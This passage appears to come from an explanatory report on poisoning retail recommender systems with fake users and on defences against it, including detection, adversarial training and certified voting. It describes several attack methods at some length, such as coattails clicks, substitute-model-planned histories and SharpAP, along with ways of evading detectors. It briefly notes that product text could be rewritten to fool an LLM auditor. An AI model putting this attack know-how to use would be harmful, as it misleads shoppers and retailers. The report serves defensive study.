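Zhan and colleagues also point out that an attacker who wants to raise a product's rank only needs to close the gap with the products above it. They found that recent defences worked well against attacks on the counts but not well enough against attacks on rankings. One remedy is a cryptographic proof that the device followed the random procedure. A fake user could still claim to have bought the kettle, but would then count only once on average. The experiments tested popularity estimates and did not cover recommenders trained on the noisy data.

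Differential privacy can also help against poisoning if the retailer collects exact records and adds noise during training, which limits how much any one record can change the model. The NIST (2025) taxonomy lists this as a defence against targeted attacks and warns that it may reduce accuracy. Noise added on devices can instead increase the influence of fake users. The NSA recommends differential privacy for protecting sensitive data and mentions the loss of accuracy, but does not warn of this risk.

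### Suppliers, staff and competitors' websites

Some training records come from suppliers or are handled by staff. If only a few people can change past records, an attacker has fewer useful passwords to steal, but honest corrections, such as fixing a mistyped delivery, take longer. A supplier can sign its data feed digitally. It computes a short code from the file's contents and signs the code with a secret key, and the retailer checks the signature with the matching public key. Changing even one digit in the file afterwards makes the check fail. Small suppliers that can't set this up may have to send their data another way or have it left out.

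The NSA recommends a signed, append-only log, with each revision signed by the person who made it. If the database fails its check when training starts, the NSA recommends stopping training and auditing the data. A retailer that retrains nightly would then keep using yesterday's model. If a supplier is found to have sent false figures, the retailer can also use the log to identify which records to remove before retraining.

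A signature shows who sent a record and that nobody altered it, but not that the record is true. The resellers who ordered more LaserJet printers than they needed could have signed every order. To detect inflated orders, a manufacturer would do better to compare a shop's orders with its sales.

Signatures don't help with prices scraped from competitors' websites, because a competitor has no reason to sign them. The NSA's advice on data collected from the open web gives the example of trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many sites, so that an attacker has to poison many sites at once. A retailer could similarly accept a rival's price cut from £20 to £15 only when a second source confirms it, and otherwise keep £20 on file. With three sources it could take the middle price, which one false price can't push outside the range of the other two.

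The sources must be independent. A price-comparison site that takes its figures directly from the rival may repeat the false price, and a second scraper on the same network may receive the same page. A check from an ordinary home connection is harder for the rival to recognise. Waiting for a second source delays the shop's response to real price changes. If that source updates once a day, the shop will miss a genuine four-hour sale.

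### What official guidance asks for

The NIST taxonomy cites a proof that some targeted attacks on a chosen subgroup can't be prevented. To reduce the risk, it suggests controlling access, cleaning and validating the data, and keeping evidence that shows where the data came from and that nobody has altered it. NIST describes the document as voluntary guidance.

The NSA's guidance is more practical. It is voluntary and lists ten general measures, including encryption, secure storage and tracking the origin of data. The announcement by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), encourages defence firms, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to read the guidance. It does not name retailers, but the guidance is for organisations that use AI in their daily work, which would include many shops.

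Two of the recommendations fit retail badly. The first is to use only data from authoritative sources as far as possible, but a retailer's data comes mainly from people it doesn't know. A fake order placed through the ordinary checkout has a correct log entry and passes every integrity check. The second is to repeat testing whenever new data or user feedback enters the model. Retailers could automate this for a recommender that updates nightly, but a pricing algorithm that learns from each sale would need testing after every sale.

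### Whether the law reaches retail models

The US rule on fake reviews took full effect in October 2024. According to the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC's) *Warning Letter* (2025), businesses may not write or sell fake reviews, or buy reviews that they know or should know are fake. A court can impose penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The rule also covers star ratings without text. A retailer that merely hosts other people's reviews is not liable for them, and FTC staff say the rule does not require it to investigate whether they are fake. The rule bans buying and selling fake followers and views, but only as signs of influence on social media, so its wording does not cover fake orders and clicks in a shop.

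UK law demands more of shops that publish reviews. Schedule 20 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* makes submitting or commissioning a fake review unfair in all circumstances, as the law firm CMS explains in *No more faux five-stars*. Publishers must also take "reasonable and proportionate steps" to keep fake reviews out, according to Travers Smith's *Preventing fake reviews*. The rules have applied since 6 April 2025 and cover stars, rankings and combined review data, according to Taylor Wessing's *New rules on fake and misleading consumer reviews*. Removing fake reviews indirectly helps a recommender that learns from ratings, but the rules don't cover the clicks and orders that train most retail models.

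Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, with measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. High-risk systems that keep learning in use must also limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training. The high-risk category covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, but not ordinary product pricing, stock ordering or shop recommendations. However, a retailer that uses AI to decide which shoppers may pay in instalments could be running a high-risk system.

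## How are fake shoppers found before a recommender learns from them?

Entry rules make false records expensive, but an attacker can still pay to create them. A hired buyer who keeps a kettle for 30 days looks like any other customer at the checkout, so the retailer has to find the buyer's account afterwards by comparing it with other accounts. A detection system calculates signals for each account, such as how closely its history matches other histories, combines them into a score and flags accounts whose score passes a threshold. A second check that takes more work may clear some of them. The retailer removes the accounts that are still flagged and trains the recommender on the remaining data.

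The *detection rate*, or recall, is the share of fake users that the system flags. The *false alarm rate* is the share of genuine users that it flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged accounts that are fake. A shop rarely knows which accounts are fake, so it can't easily measure any of these. Most researchers add their own fake users to public data, treat everyone in the original data as genuine, and count how many of the added users a detector finds.

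The survey by Wang and colleagues distinguishes between filters trained on labelled examples of past attacks and clustering methods, which need no labels and pick out groups unlike the majority.

### Odd ratings and near-identical accounts

The simplest signals describe a single account. Feng, Yang and colleagues use five in *Is There A Bottom Line for Poisoning?*: how many products the account has rated, its average rating overall, its average for popular products, its average for unpopular products, and how far its ratings differ from the usual ones. An account that gives five stars to one obscure kettle and random ratings to everything else will probably stand out on at least one signal.

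Attackers can evade detection by imitating ordinary behaviour. Feng and colleagues tested DegreeSAD, a detector that relies on the popularity of the products each account has rated, on data from Douban, a Chinese review site. Fake users made up 0.35 per cent of accounts. DegreeSAD found 94 per cent of the fake accounts when they rated products at random, but only 27 per cent when the attacker used a trained substitute model to help plan their rating histories.

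An attacker who builds accounts from one template also leaves a group of nearly identical histories, which *principal component analysis* (PCA) can bring out. PCA finds the directions in which shoppers' histories vary most. Let x_i be shopper i's row in the table of shoppers and products, minus the average row. With n shoppers, the variance along a direction v of length 1 is

[(x_1 · v)² + (x_2 · v)² + … + (x_n · v)²] / n

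Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which shoppers' histories vary most, then the next best direction at right angles to it, and so on. Suppose 60 fake users all differ from the average shopper by a distance a in the same direction. They add 60a²/n to the variance along that direction, where n is the number of shoppers. If 60 genuine shoppers differ by the same distance, but in 60 directions at right angles to one another, they add only a²/n along each. Keeping only the directions with the most variance therefore preserves the pattern that the fake users share and discards most individual quirks. In the reduced data, the fake histories point almost the same way, and the system can flag any account that lies too close to another.

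This worked better on early attacks than on later ones. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested an older PCA detector, PCA-VarSelect, against six attacks. On film ratings, it found 53 and 75 per cent of the fake users in the two oldest attacks and none in the four newer ones, which use deep learning to construct the fake users' histories. On Amazon clothing data, it wrongly flagged more than 3,000 of the 10,560 genuine shoppers (about 32 per cent).

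### The coattails attack on Taobao

*Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the "Ride Item's Coattails" attack on Taobao with a few fraudsters who all click the same popular products and one low-quality product. In a kitchen shop, a ring of accounts might open the three best-selling appliances, including a toaster, and then an obscure kettle. The recommender would then begin to show the kettle to people who view the toaster.

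The fake accounts can be detected as a group because they clicked the same set of products. They are hard to spot individually, since the fake clicks on the toaster are mixed with thousands of genuine ones and an account that looks at four kitchen products is unremarkable. If the retailer draws a dot for every shopper and every product, and a line for every click, the ring of fake accounts forms a dense block. The block is a *biclique* if every shopper in it has clicked every product in it. Genuine toaster shoppers rarely form a large biclique because they go on to look at many different things.

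*Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced RICD, the first detector aimed at this attack, and reported that it found fake clicks quickly and effectively in real shop data. RICD searches for near-bicliques, which are groups of shoppers and products where almost every shopper has clicked almost every product, and treats every click inside one as fake. It needs no labelled examples, but somebody has to adjust its settings by hand.

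Yu and colleagues, two of them affiliated with Alibaba, later tested RICD on about 3 million links between a million Taobao shoppers and 380,000 products. They had labels, mostly from experts, for only about 4 per cent of the links, and roughly one labelled link in seven was fake. They also tested it on data from a public competition on detecting the attack. The table compares RICD with two other approaches.

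| Detector | Taobao: precision | Taobao: recall | Competition: precision | Competition: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RICD | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Dense core | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| GFDN | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

RICD missed no labelled fake clicks on Taobao, but more than half of the clicks it flagged were genuine. Yu and colleagues attribute its weakness to its reliance on near-bicliques, a pattern they consider too strict to catch fake clicks on unpopular products. That explanation fits the competition data but not the Taobao results, where RICD's errors were false alarms.

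A dense core is a looser pattern. The retailer deletes every shopper with fewer than α products and every product with fewer than β shoppers, and repeats this until there are none left to delete. What remains is the (α, β)-core. The results in the table overstate how well this method works, because Yu and colleagues tried many values of α and β and reported the best.

Their own system, GFDN, records which of many such cores each shopper and product belongs to. It combines this with other information about them, groups shoppers who behave alike, and learns from the labels to estimate the probability that each click is fake. When the researchers removed the core information, recall on Taobao fell from 0.98 to 0.59. Removing the groups of shoppers made hardly any difference, so GFDN seems to rely mainly on the dense cores.

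The labels make the task somewhat easier than it would be in a shop. Yu and colleagues automatically labelled a click genuine if its shopper or product had no other clicks, and a search for dense blocks never flags such a click. However, the tests use a real attack in a real marketplace, which is rare in this field. RICD is now mainly of historical interest, but GFDN still relies on dense blocks.

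Shoppers can also form blocks for innocent reasons. Parents at one school buy the same uniform in August, and collectors chase the same limited editions. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) applied their detector from *Meet Trick With Trick* to real data and found genuine users with duplicate behaviour as well as suspicious ones. Removing only the suspect clicks does less damage than closing the accounts, since a hired buyer's other purchases may be real. A few fake orders in an otherwise genuine history are harder to detect because the account as a whole looks normal.

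### Histories that make no sense as shopping

The methods above use records of who clicked what, but no information about the products themselves. They might all miss an account that bought a kettle, a wedding veil, a fishing reel and a child's car seat, a combination that a person would question. SemanticShield, a two-stage detector by Li and colleagues, automates that check.

The first stage takes little computation. It flags an account if its history, after PCA, is too similar to any other account's, or if too many of its products are among the shop's least popular. The system treats all other accounts as genuine. In the second stage, a language model receives each flagged account's list of products, with their titles and descriptions, and some background on how real users of the site behave. It then judges whether the user is genuine. In the first version, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored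 each account from 1 to 5, and scores below 3 counted as fake.

SemanticShield itself uses Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a much smaller model that is cheaper to run. The researchers trained it by having it write several answers about the same account, scoring each automatically, and making the better-than-average answers more likely. The score depended mainly on whether the verdict was correct, with a larger penalty for missing a fake user than for accusing a genuine one. Answers also scored higher for following the required format, setting out numbered steps, and reaching a verdict consistent with their reasoning.

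The tests used data on film ratings, news reading and Amazon clothing, with fake users equal to 1 per cent of genuine ones. Averaged over six attacks, SemanticShield found between 99.4 and 100 per cent of the fake users, depending on the data set. It wrongly flagged 0.07 per cent of genuine users in the film data and 0.51 per cent in the clothing data. The much larger Llama model, without the training, found 86 to 93 per cent of the fake users and wrongly flagged more genuine ones.

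The training examples came from the same six attack methods, so these results are less surprising than they look. GOAT and FedRecAttack, which were not in the training data, provide a better test. SemanticShield found at least 96.7 per cent of their fake users on every data set, with about as many false alarms as before. This is good evidence that it can detect attacks it was not trained on.

But none of the eight attacks was designed to get past a language model. An attacker who knew about the audit could have each account buy a teapot, mugs and loose tea along with the target kettle, which is a plausible combination. Wang and colleagues describe CopyAttack, which copies real users' histories from another platform. These histories should look plausible because real people produced them. A merchant could also rewrite the kettle's description to suit the accounts, which is a risk for any model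 that reads product text.

The clothing test also kept only the most active users. Many customers of an ordinary shop have bought only two items, which leaves much less data to audit.

### Attacks with very few fake users

Dense blocks and near-identical histories are easier to find when an attacker uses many accounts, so a careful attacker uses few. Feng and colleagues built their detector, STOP, to catch these smaller attacks. It links two accounts when they have rated enough of the same products, then sets aside genuine-looking accounts with only weak ties to possible attackers, because thousands of chance overlaps would otherwise hide a handful of fake users. STOP then separates the remaining links into more and less informative ones and learns a boundary around normal behaviour.

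When fake users made up 0.35 to 1.65 per cent of accounts, STOP found nearly all of them in almost every test and rarely flagged more than 1 per cent of genuine users. Its lowest detection rate was 71 per cent, for one attack on a small film site with only six fake users.

The researchers then reduced the attacks on Douban until detection failed. With six fake users, or 0.2 per cent of accounts, STOP missed every fake user in one type of attack. With three, it missed four types entirely, including the simple random and bandwagon attacks, though it still caught every fake user in the rest. Average accuracy can stay the same while one promoted product is recommended more widely, so the small change in the recommender's accuracy doesn't establish Feng and colleagues' claim that attacks this small do no substantial damage. Mao and colleagues promoted products with similarly small shares of fake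 users.

It is also unclear whether the limit depends on the percentage of fake accounts or on their number. On a platform with a million users, 0.1 per cent is 1,000 fake users, who would leave a much clearer pattern than three would. However, STOP's running time grows with the square of the number of users. It took 32 minutes on a data set of about 6,000, so the same server would need more than a year and a half for a million.

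Yang, Feng and colleagues look for fake shoppers partly by trying to identify the attacker's target early. An attacker can vary almost everything in a fake account's history, but the account generally has to interact with the product it promotes. Their method reduced false alarm rates by an average of 10 to 26 per cent compared with competing detectors, depending on the kind of attack.

### Why most flagged accounts can be genuine

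A low false alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms, since genuine shoppers vastly outnumber fake ones. Suppose a shop has 100,000 accounts, 1 per cent of them fake, and a detector with 95 per cent recall and a 2 per cent false alarm rate. It flags 950 of the 1,000 fake users and 1,980 of the 99,000 genuine ones. Of the 2,930 flagged accounts, 68 per cent, or about two thirds, belong to genuine shoppers. In general,

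precision = εr / (εr + (1 − ε)f)

where ε is the contamination rate measured by accounts, r is recall and f is the false alarm rate. The next table keeps recall at 95 per cent.

| Fake accounts | Genuine share of flagged accounts, 2% false alarms | Genuine share of flagged accounts, 0.5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% | 9% |
| 1% | 68% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 84% |

SemanticShield's clothing result is close to the middle row of the last column. If 1 per cent of users were fake, about a third of the accounts it flagged would be genuine, despite its nearly perfect recall.

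The same arithmetic applies to reported precision. ATF, an older fraud-detection system for Taobao, achieved precision and recall above 0.97 in its developers' tests. That precision would carry over to daily use only if the test contained a realistic share of fraud. A detector with precision and recall of 0.97 on a half-fraudulent test set would wrongly flag 3 per cent of genuine cases. If only 1 per cent of cases in daily use were fraudulent, only about a quarter of its flags would be correct.

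A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two independent checks each wrongly flag 2 per cent of genuine shoppers, only 0.04 per cent of genuine shoppers would fail both. In practice, a genuine shopper who buys unusual things may fail both, so the real figure will be higher.

### Deleting histories or giving them less weight

False alarms mainly affect shoppers with unusual tastes. SemanticShield first flags people who buy unpopular products, then relies on the language model to clear the honest ones. If the shop deletes a genuine fountain-pen enthusiast's history, the recommender has no record of what that person likes and may fall back on bestsellers. Other enthusiasts also get worse recommendations. Removing 2 per cent of a bestseller's 10,000 buyers makes little difference, but if a rare ink has 12 buyers and the detector removes five, the recommender has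 little left to learn from.

Averages can hide harm to shoppers with unusual tastes. On the clothing data, the share of shoppers whose top 50 recommendations included a product they actually chose was 2.57 per cent before the attack, 2.47 per cent during it and 2.55 per cent after SemanticShield's audit. Li and colleagues did not report separate figures for shoppers with unusual tastes, so their results don't measure this harm, though it is a reasonable inference. The figures are also weak evidence of the audit's benefit, because they don't show how often the promoted products appeared before and after it.

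The shop can repair part of the damage by training the products' numbers without the flagged histories, then using those numbers to work out what each flagged shopper might like. The pen enthusiast gets personal recommendations again, and if the account is fake, it has no influence on anyone else's. However, the rare ink's numbers are still trained without the evidence from five of its buyers.

Down-weighting keeps some of that evidence. In training, the shop multiplies the error on each shopper's history by a weight between 0 and 1, where 0 has the same effect as deletion. The weight may come from a detector's score. Alternatively, the recommender may adjust it as it learns, which Wang and colleagues call confidence-aware training.

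If the shop with 2,930 flagged accounts gives each a weight of 0.2, the 1,980 genuine shoppers among them keep as much influence as 396 ordinary accounts, and the 950 fake users keep as much as 190. The fake users might not matter for a toaster with 10,000 buyers, but they could easily outweigh the real buyers of an ink that has only 12.

Deletion therefore suits cases with strong evidence, such as 50 accounts that share one payment card and all promote the same kettle. Down-weighting is better for accounts that are merely odd, provided the shop also limits how much flagged accounts can together add to any one product. Either way, the 50 fake users the detector missed keep their full weight, and the harm they do depends on how the recommender is trained.

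## Can a recommender be trained so that undetected fake users do little harm?

A retailer can choose a training method that makes recommendations less sensitive to a few false histories, even if it doesn't know which fake users its detector missed. Most of these methods are supported only by experiments. One has a proof that the damage is limited, but the proof covers only small attacks.

### How fake users move a product's vector

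A collaborative filtering model keeps a short list of numbers, called a *vector*, for each shopper and each product. To score a product for a shopper, the model multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. If the shopper's vector is (1, 0) and a kettle's is (0.1, 0.8), the score is 1 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.1.

A common training method, Bayesian Personalised Ranking (BPR), compares a product i that shopper u bought with a product j that the shopper didn't buy. It adjusts the vectors to reduce the error

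−ln σ(p_u · q_i − p_u · q_j)

where p_u is the shopper's vector, q_i and q_j are the products' vectors, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Each adjustment pulls the bought product's vector in the direction of the buyer's.

Suppose 20 fake users have bought the shop's popular toaster, so their vectors lie near those of genuine toaster buyers, at about (1, 0). They then buy the kettle. If the products compared with it also score 0.1 and the training step is 0.05, one pass through the 20 purchases moves the kettle's first number from 0.1 to about 0.54. Its score for every genuine toaster buyer rises by the same amount. The vector of a kettle with thousands of real buyers would move much less, because training on their purchases would keep pulling it back.

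### Training against the worst small disturbance

*Adversarial training* means training a model while adding worst-case disturbances, so that small manipulations change it less. For recommenders, the usual version disturbs the vectors and leaves the purchase records alone. It minimises

L(Θ) + λ · L(Θ + Δ), where Δ = arg max L(Θ + Δ) subject to ‖Δ‖ ≤ ρ

Here Θ stands for all the vectors, L is the ordinary training error, Δ is the disturbance, ρ is its maximum size and λ sets how much the disturbed error counts. In practice the retailer would:

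1. Train the recommender in the ordinary way for a while.
2. Take a batch of purchases and calculate the direction in which a small change to the vectors would raise the error fastest.
3. Shift a copy of the vectors a distance ρ in that direction.
4. Adjust the original vectors to reduce the error at both positions, then return to step 2 with a new batch.

Suppose a shopper's favourite teapot scores 0.60 and the promoted kettle 0.54. A slight shift in the vectors would put the kettle first, so the error under that shift is high, and training widens the gap between the two scores. Fake users then have to shift the scores further to put the kettle first.

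The extra calculations slow training, and changing ρ requires retraining. A method that adjusts the model when it makes recommendations would avoid this retraining. The formula also doesn't relate ρ to a number of fake users, so a retailer can't use it to work out how large an attack the model will withstand.

### A different disturbance for each shopper

The first widely used version, Adversarial Personalised Ranking (APR), applies the same size of disturbance, ρ, to everyone, but most attacks reach only a minority of shoppers. A large disturbance protects that minority but degrades what the model has learned about everyone else, while a small one leaves the minority exposed. *Improving the Shortest Plank* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two users. A disturbance of 0.7 protected the vulnerable user but spoiled the other's recommendations, and a disturbance of 0.2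 did the opposite. This is weak evidence because it covers only two users. APR's average accuracy was higher than that of ordinary training on all three of the paper's data sets, so any loss falls on particular people and does not show in the average.

VAT (vulnerability-aware adversarial training) estimates which users are vulnerable to an attack. Its developers attacked a recommender and checked every 30 training passes whether the promoted item had entered each user's top 50 recommendations. Most users were never affected, many were affected at some checks but not others, and almost none were affected at every check. The users at greatest risk were those whose histories the model already fitted well. A model that fits someone's history closely will also pick up the false connections that fake users have created.

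VAT therefore sets the disturbance from each shopper's current training error L_u and the average error L̄:

ρ_u = ρ · σ(L̄ / (L_u − L̄))

VAT's stated aim is to apply a larger disturbance to well-fitted shoppers, but the published equation gives them a smaller one. A shopper with half the average error gets 0.12ρ, and one with twice the average gets 0.73ρ. This may be a misprint, so anyone who wants to use VAT should compare the equation with the released code.

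The same six researchers proposed a second rule, PamaCF, in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024). It depends on the length of the shopper's vector, ‖p_u‖, compared with the average length m:

ρ_u = ρ · σ((‖p_u‖ − m) / m)

A shopper with a vector of average length gets a push of 0.5ρ, and one with a vector twice as long gets 0.73ρ. The reasoning is that a long vector can tolerate a bigger push. Moving (2, 0) by 0.3 hardly changes its direction, but the same push could reduce (0.3, 0) to zero.

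The researchers tested both methods on check-ins from the location app Gowalla, data on businesses from Yelp and clicks on news articles from MIND. Fake users made up 1 per cent of accounts and promoted five items that had appeared in nobody's top 50. Two of the attacks, random and bandwagon, were simple, while DP and Rev use optimisation to construct the fake histories. The table gives the Gowalla results for a basic recommender. Target exposure is the percentage of users whose top 50 included any one promoted place, averaged over the five places. Clean accuracy is the percentage of the places held back for testing that appeared in users' top 20.

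| Training | Exposure: random | Exposure: bandwagon | Exposure: DP | Exposure: Rev | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.148 | 0.120 | 0.201 | 0.246 | 11.35 |
| APR | 0.201 | 0.184 | 0.034 | 0.261 | 13.06 |
| VAT | 0.121 | 0.101 | 0.028 | 0.103 | 13.42 |
| PamaCF | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.021 | 0.079 | 13.48 |

Using the same disturbance size for every user made three of the four attacks slightly more successful. PamaCF did best throughout, cutting exposure under the Rev attack from about 25 users in 10,000 to 8. Against the random attack, VAT's advantage over ordinary training was no larger than the variation between runs.

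Results were less impressive with other recommenders. On Gowalla, with a neural network recommender, PamaCF reduced the Rev attack's exposure only from 0.210 to 0.186 per cent. On Yelp, VAT reduced it from 1.76 to 0.93 per cent with LightGCN, a recommender that also passes information along chains of linked users and items. A rival defence in the same test, which discards records whose user and item vectors match poorly, increased exposure to almost 6 per cent. It presumably discarded honest records and kept false ones, because the attack had already made the false ones look like good matches.

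Only the VAT paper tests an adaptive attack, and it tests just one. Zhang and colleagues redesigned the DP attack to account for the defence, and exposure under VAT rose from 0.028 to 0.033 per cent. This small rise is encouraging, but they could not adapt the Rev attack, which was the stronger of the two against ordinary training. The two papers also do not independently confirm each other, because they share their authors, data and baseline figures.

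### Can robustness and accuracy rise together?

In image recognition, adversarial training tends to make a model less accurate on undisturbed pictures. Zhang and colleagues claim that a recommender can gain on both counts, and they prove it for a very simple one. It has a single product, which each shopper either likes (r = 1) or dislikes (r = −1). The vectors of those who like it scatter around a central vector ū, and the vectors of those who dislike it scatter around −ū. With n genuine and n′ fake users, the product's vector starts at

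v = (sum of r·p over all genuine and fake users) / (n + n′)

After some ordinary training, they compare one more ordinary pass with one adversarial pass. The adversarial pass leaves a lower probability of misjudging a genuine shopper, with or without fake users, provided that the scatter is small compared with ū and

ρ < min(‖p_u‖, ‖ū‖) / (ηλ)

where η is the size of the training step. Below this limit, a larger disturbance improves the guaranteed reduction in error. The limit depends on the length of the shopper's own vector, which is where PamaCF's rule comes from. In a check on five Gowalla users, the quality of recommendations improved up to a certain disturbance and dropped sharply beyond it.

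The theorem compares the two methods after the same number of passes, not after both have finished learning. The bounds on the improvement include the factor 1 + λ, so the adversarial term may work partly like a larger training step. Ordinary training might then catch up with more passes.

The experiments are consistent with the theorem. PamaCF raised accuracy on clean data from 11.35 to 13.48 per cent on Gowalla, from 3.76 to 4.18 on Yelp and from 1.20 to 1.30 on MIND. However, the ordinary recommender scored higher on Gowalla under the DP and Rev attacks (about 8.2) than on clean data (7.16), as measured by NDCG, which gives more credit for relevant items near the top of the list. Poisoning shouldn't improve a recommender, so some of PamaCF's apparent gain may come from a poorly tuned comparison. It seems safe to say that adversarial training need not lower average accuracy, but it is less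 certain that it reliably raises it.

### Giving suspicious histories less influence

LoRec, an earlier method from the same group, uses a language model's general knowledge to judge whether a user's history looks genuine, then reduces the influence of suspicious users during training. The group built it for recommenders that predict the next purchase from the order of earlier ones, and says it is hard to extend to ordinary collaborative filtering.

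The PamaCF experiments on news data included LoRec's detector, which was trained on examples of the random attack. The detector cut exposure from 0.032 to 0.020 per cent under that attack and from 0.169 to 0.083 per cent under the bandwagon attack. PamaCF, which needs no examples of fake users, cut exposure under the bandwagon attack to 0.016 per cent. The detector hardly changed clean accuracy, so it did little harm to genuine readers on average.

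Cooperative training dilutes false records with extra training data, so the retailer doesn't have to find them or delete anyone's history. Three recommenders train together, and when two confidently predict the same rating for a product a shopper hasn't rated, the third uses that prediction as an extra training record. However, all three learn from the same poisoned data. If 50 fake users lead two models to predict confidently that toaster buyers want the kettle, the third will learn the same error from those predictions.

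### A guarantee by vote

*Certified robustness* is a proof that no attack within a stated size can push performance below a stated level. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents what it describes as the first such proof for recommenders under data poisoning. The proof builds on the idea that a small random group of shoppers will often contain no fake users.

PORE draws s shoppers at random from the full set of n and trains a recommender on their histories alone, using any existing recommendation method. It repeats this many times with different groups. Each recommender votes for a few products for every shopper in its group, and the products with the most votes make up that shopper's final list.

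A recommender is (e, r)-provably robust for a shopper if at least r products from a given set stay on the shopper's recommendation list whatever e fake users do. If that set is the products the shopper later chose, and the list has N places, at least r/N of the recommendations are guaranteed to be correct. The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the system and gives each fake user as many ratings as they like, so it also covers adaptive attacks.

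Suppose a shop has 1,000 genuine shoppers, trains a recommender on each group of 100 and shows each shopper one product. Without an attack, 90 per cent of the recommenders from groups that include a particular shopper vote for a teapot and 10 per cent for a kettle. If an attacker adds five fake users, about 59 per cent of those groups are still free of them. Even if all the remaining groups vote for the kettle, the teapot keeps at least 0.90 × 59, or 53 per cent of the votes, and the kettle gets at most 0.10 × 59 + 41, or 47 per cent, so the shopper is still certain to see the teapot. With a sixth fake user, the proportion of clean groups falls to about 54 per cent and the teapot is no longer guaranteed to win.

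It is harder for an attacker to remove every correct product from a longer list, because the attacker must push several products past the correct ones and each recommender has a limited number of votes. With a list of ten and one vote per recommender, the theorem can guarantee that one correct product stays on the list with up to 23 fake users. This requires every clean recommender to vote for that product, which is unlikely with real shoppers.

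Using smaller groups would let the certificate cover more fake users, but each recommender would be trained on less data. *MovieLens-1M*, a public set of about a million film ratings, has 6,040 users, so 60 fake users would be about 1 per cent. Each group could have only about 70 users if half the groups were to contain none of the 60. The 1 per cent attacks used to test PamaCF are therefore hard for this certificate to cover.

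Jia and colleagues tested PORE on MovieLens data and found that, without an attack, it was about as accurate as a recommender trained on everyone. Its guarantees were much stronger than those of a similar voting method adapted from image and text classifiers. Because training a recommender on every possible group of users would be impossible, they estimate the votes from a sample of groups and allow for the sampling error. The calculation requires clean data, so a shop whose data already includes fake users would need a trusted reference set.

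The certificate covers only untargeted attacks. If PORE guarantees three correct products on a list of ten, a seller can still use fake users to get a kettle into one of the other seven places without violating the guarantee.

### A stronger attack

Attackers can borrow the mathematics of adversarial training. Fake histories designed against a substitute model may fail if the shop's real recommender works differently. SharpAP, which Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, looks among slightly disturbed versions of the substitute for the one on which the attack works worst, and improves the fake histories against that. If D_M is the false data, Θ* the substitute's parameters after training on it and L_attack the attacker's success, the attacker solves

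D_M = arg max [min L_attack(Θ* + Δ) over all ‖Δ‖ ≤ ρ]

The extra search adds little computing time and can strengthen several existing attacks, including RevAdv, which is another name for the Rev attack. On MovieLens-1M, with a BPR recommender, 1 per cent fake users and no defence, RevAdv raised the share of users who saw at least one of five promoted films in their top 20 from 2.94 to 3.33 per cent. With SharpAP added, the share reached 4.34 per cent.

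Xie and colleagues then tested the attack against PamaCF and two other defences. One was PCA detection. The other, APT, adds the retailer's own artificial users to make the model more robust. In this test the attacker wanted to promote five popular films to women without promoting them to men, and the measure of success was

D@10 = (hit rate among women) − (hit rate among men)

where the hit rate is the share of users with at least one promoted film in their top ten. The table shows D@10 for the BPR recommender.

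| Attack | No defence | PCA detection | APT | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RevAdv | 0.0153 | 0.0136 | 0.0128 | 0.0123 |
| RevAdv with SharpAP | 0.0362 | 0.0254 | 0.0279 | 0.0234 |

A value of 0.0362 means the hit rate was 3.62 percentage points higher among women. PamaCF reduced the gap to 2.34 points, the best result of the three defences. That is still well above the 1.53 points that the older attack produced with no defence.

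The gap was already 1.12 points before any attack, since women and men watch different films. SharpAP therefore added 2.50 points on the undefended recommender. If PamaCF leaves the original gap unchanged, which the experiment doesn't establish, about half of the added gap remained with the defence. D@10 is also an indirect measure of harm, because a defence could reduce it by showing the promoted films to more men, which would benefit the attacker's client.

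A second test avoids this problem by counting all users. SharpAP got a promoted film into the top ten for 1.81 per cent of users on the undefended BPR recommender and 1.46 per cent under PamaCF. RevAdv alone had managed 1.25 per cent without a defence. PamaCF helped in both tests, but a better attack more than cancelled the benefit. The attack's developers ran these experiments themselves, on one data set, and a team with an interest in the defence might have tuned PamaCF better. But the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and one who did could probably do more damage.

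### What film ratings can show about a shop

MovieLens-1M is small and dense. After Xie and colleagues kept only the five-star ratings, it had 6,014 users and 3,232 films, with entries for 1.17 per cent of user-film pairs. Their Amazon book data had 91,599 products and entries for 0.06 per cent of pairs. On the books, their strongest attack raised the share of users whose BPR top 20 included a promoted title from 0.12 to 0.16 per cent. Film data can therefore make an attack look far more powerful than it would be in a large shop, where a promoted product has many more rivals for the same 20 places.

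The effect of an attack also depends on how popular the promoted item is. With SharpAP, the share of BPR users who saw a promoted film rose from 4.67 to 7.62 per cent when the films were popular, but only from 0.29 to 0.48 per cent when they were not. An obscure film's vector starts far from most viewers' vectors. The seller of a slow-selling kettle faces the same difficulty, though an extra 19 viewers in 10,000 may still be worth paying for.

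The tests may also overstate how well the defences work. The VAT and PamaCF experiments left out every user and item with fewer than ten interactions. This excluded occasional customers, who give a model few genuine records to offset the false ones. And the researchers trained on a fixed table, which leaves out the genuine purchases that a promoted product attracts.

Film ratings also don't include prices, returns or stock levels, and someone who enjoys one thriller may watch ten more, while someone who buys a kettle probably won't need another for years. The tests are still useful for comparing defences under identical conditions and for ruling some out, since a shop has little reason to trust a defence that fails against 60 fake users on a film site.

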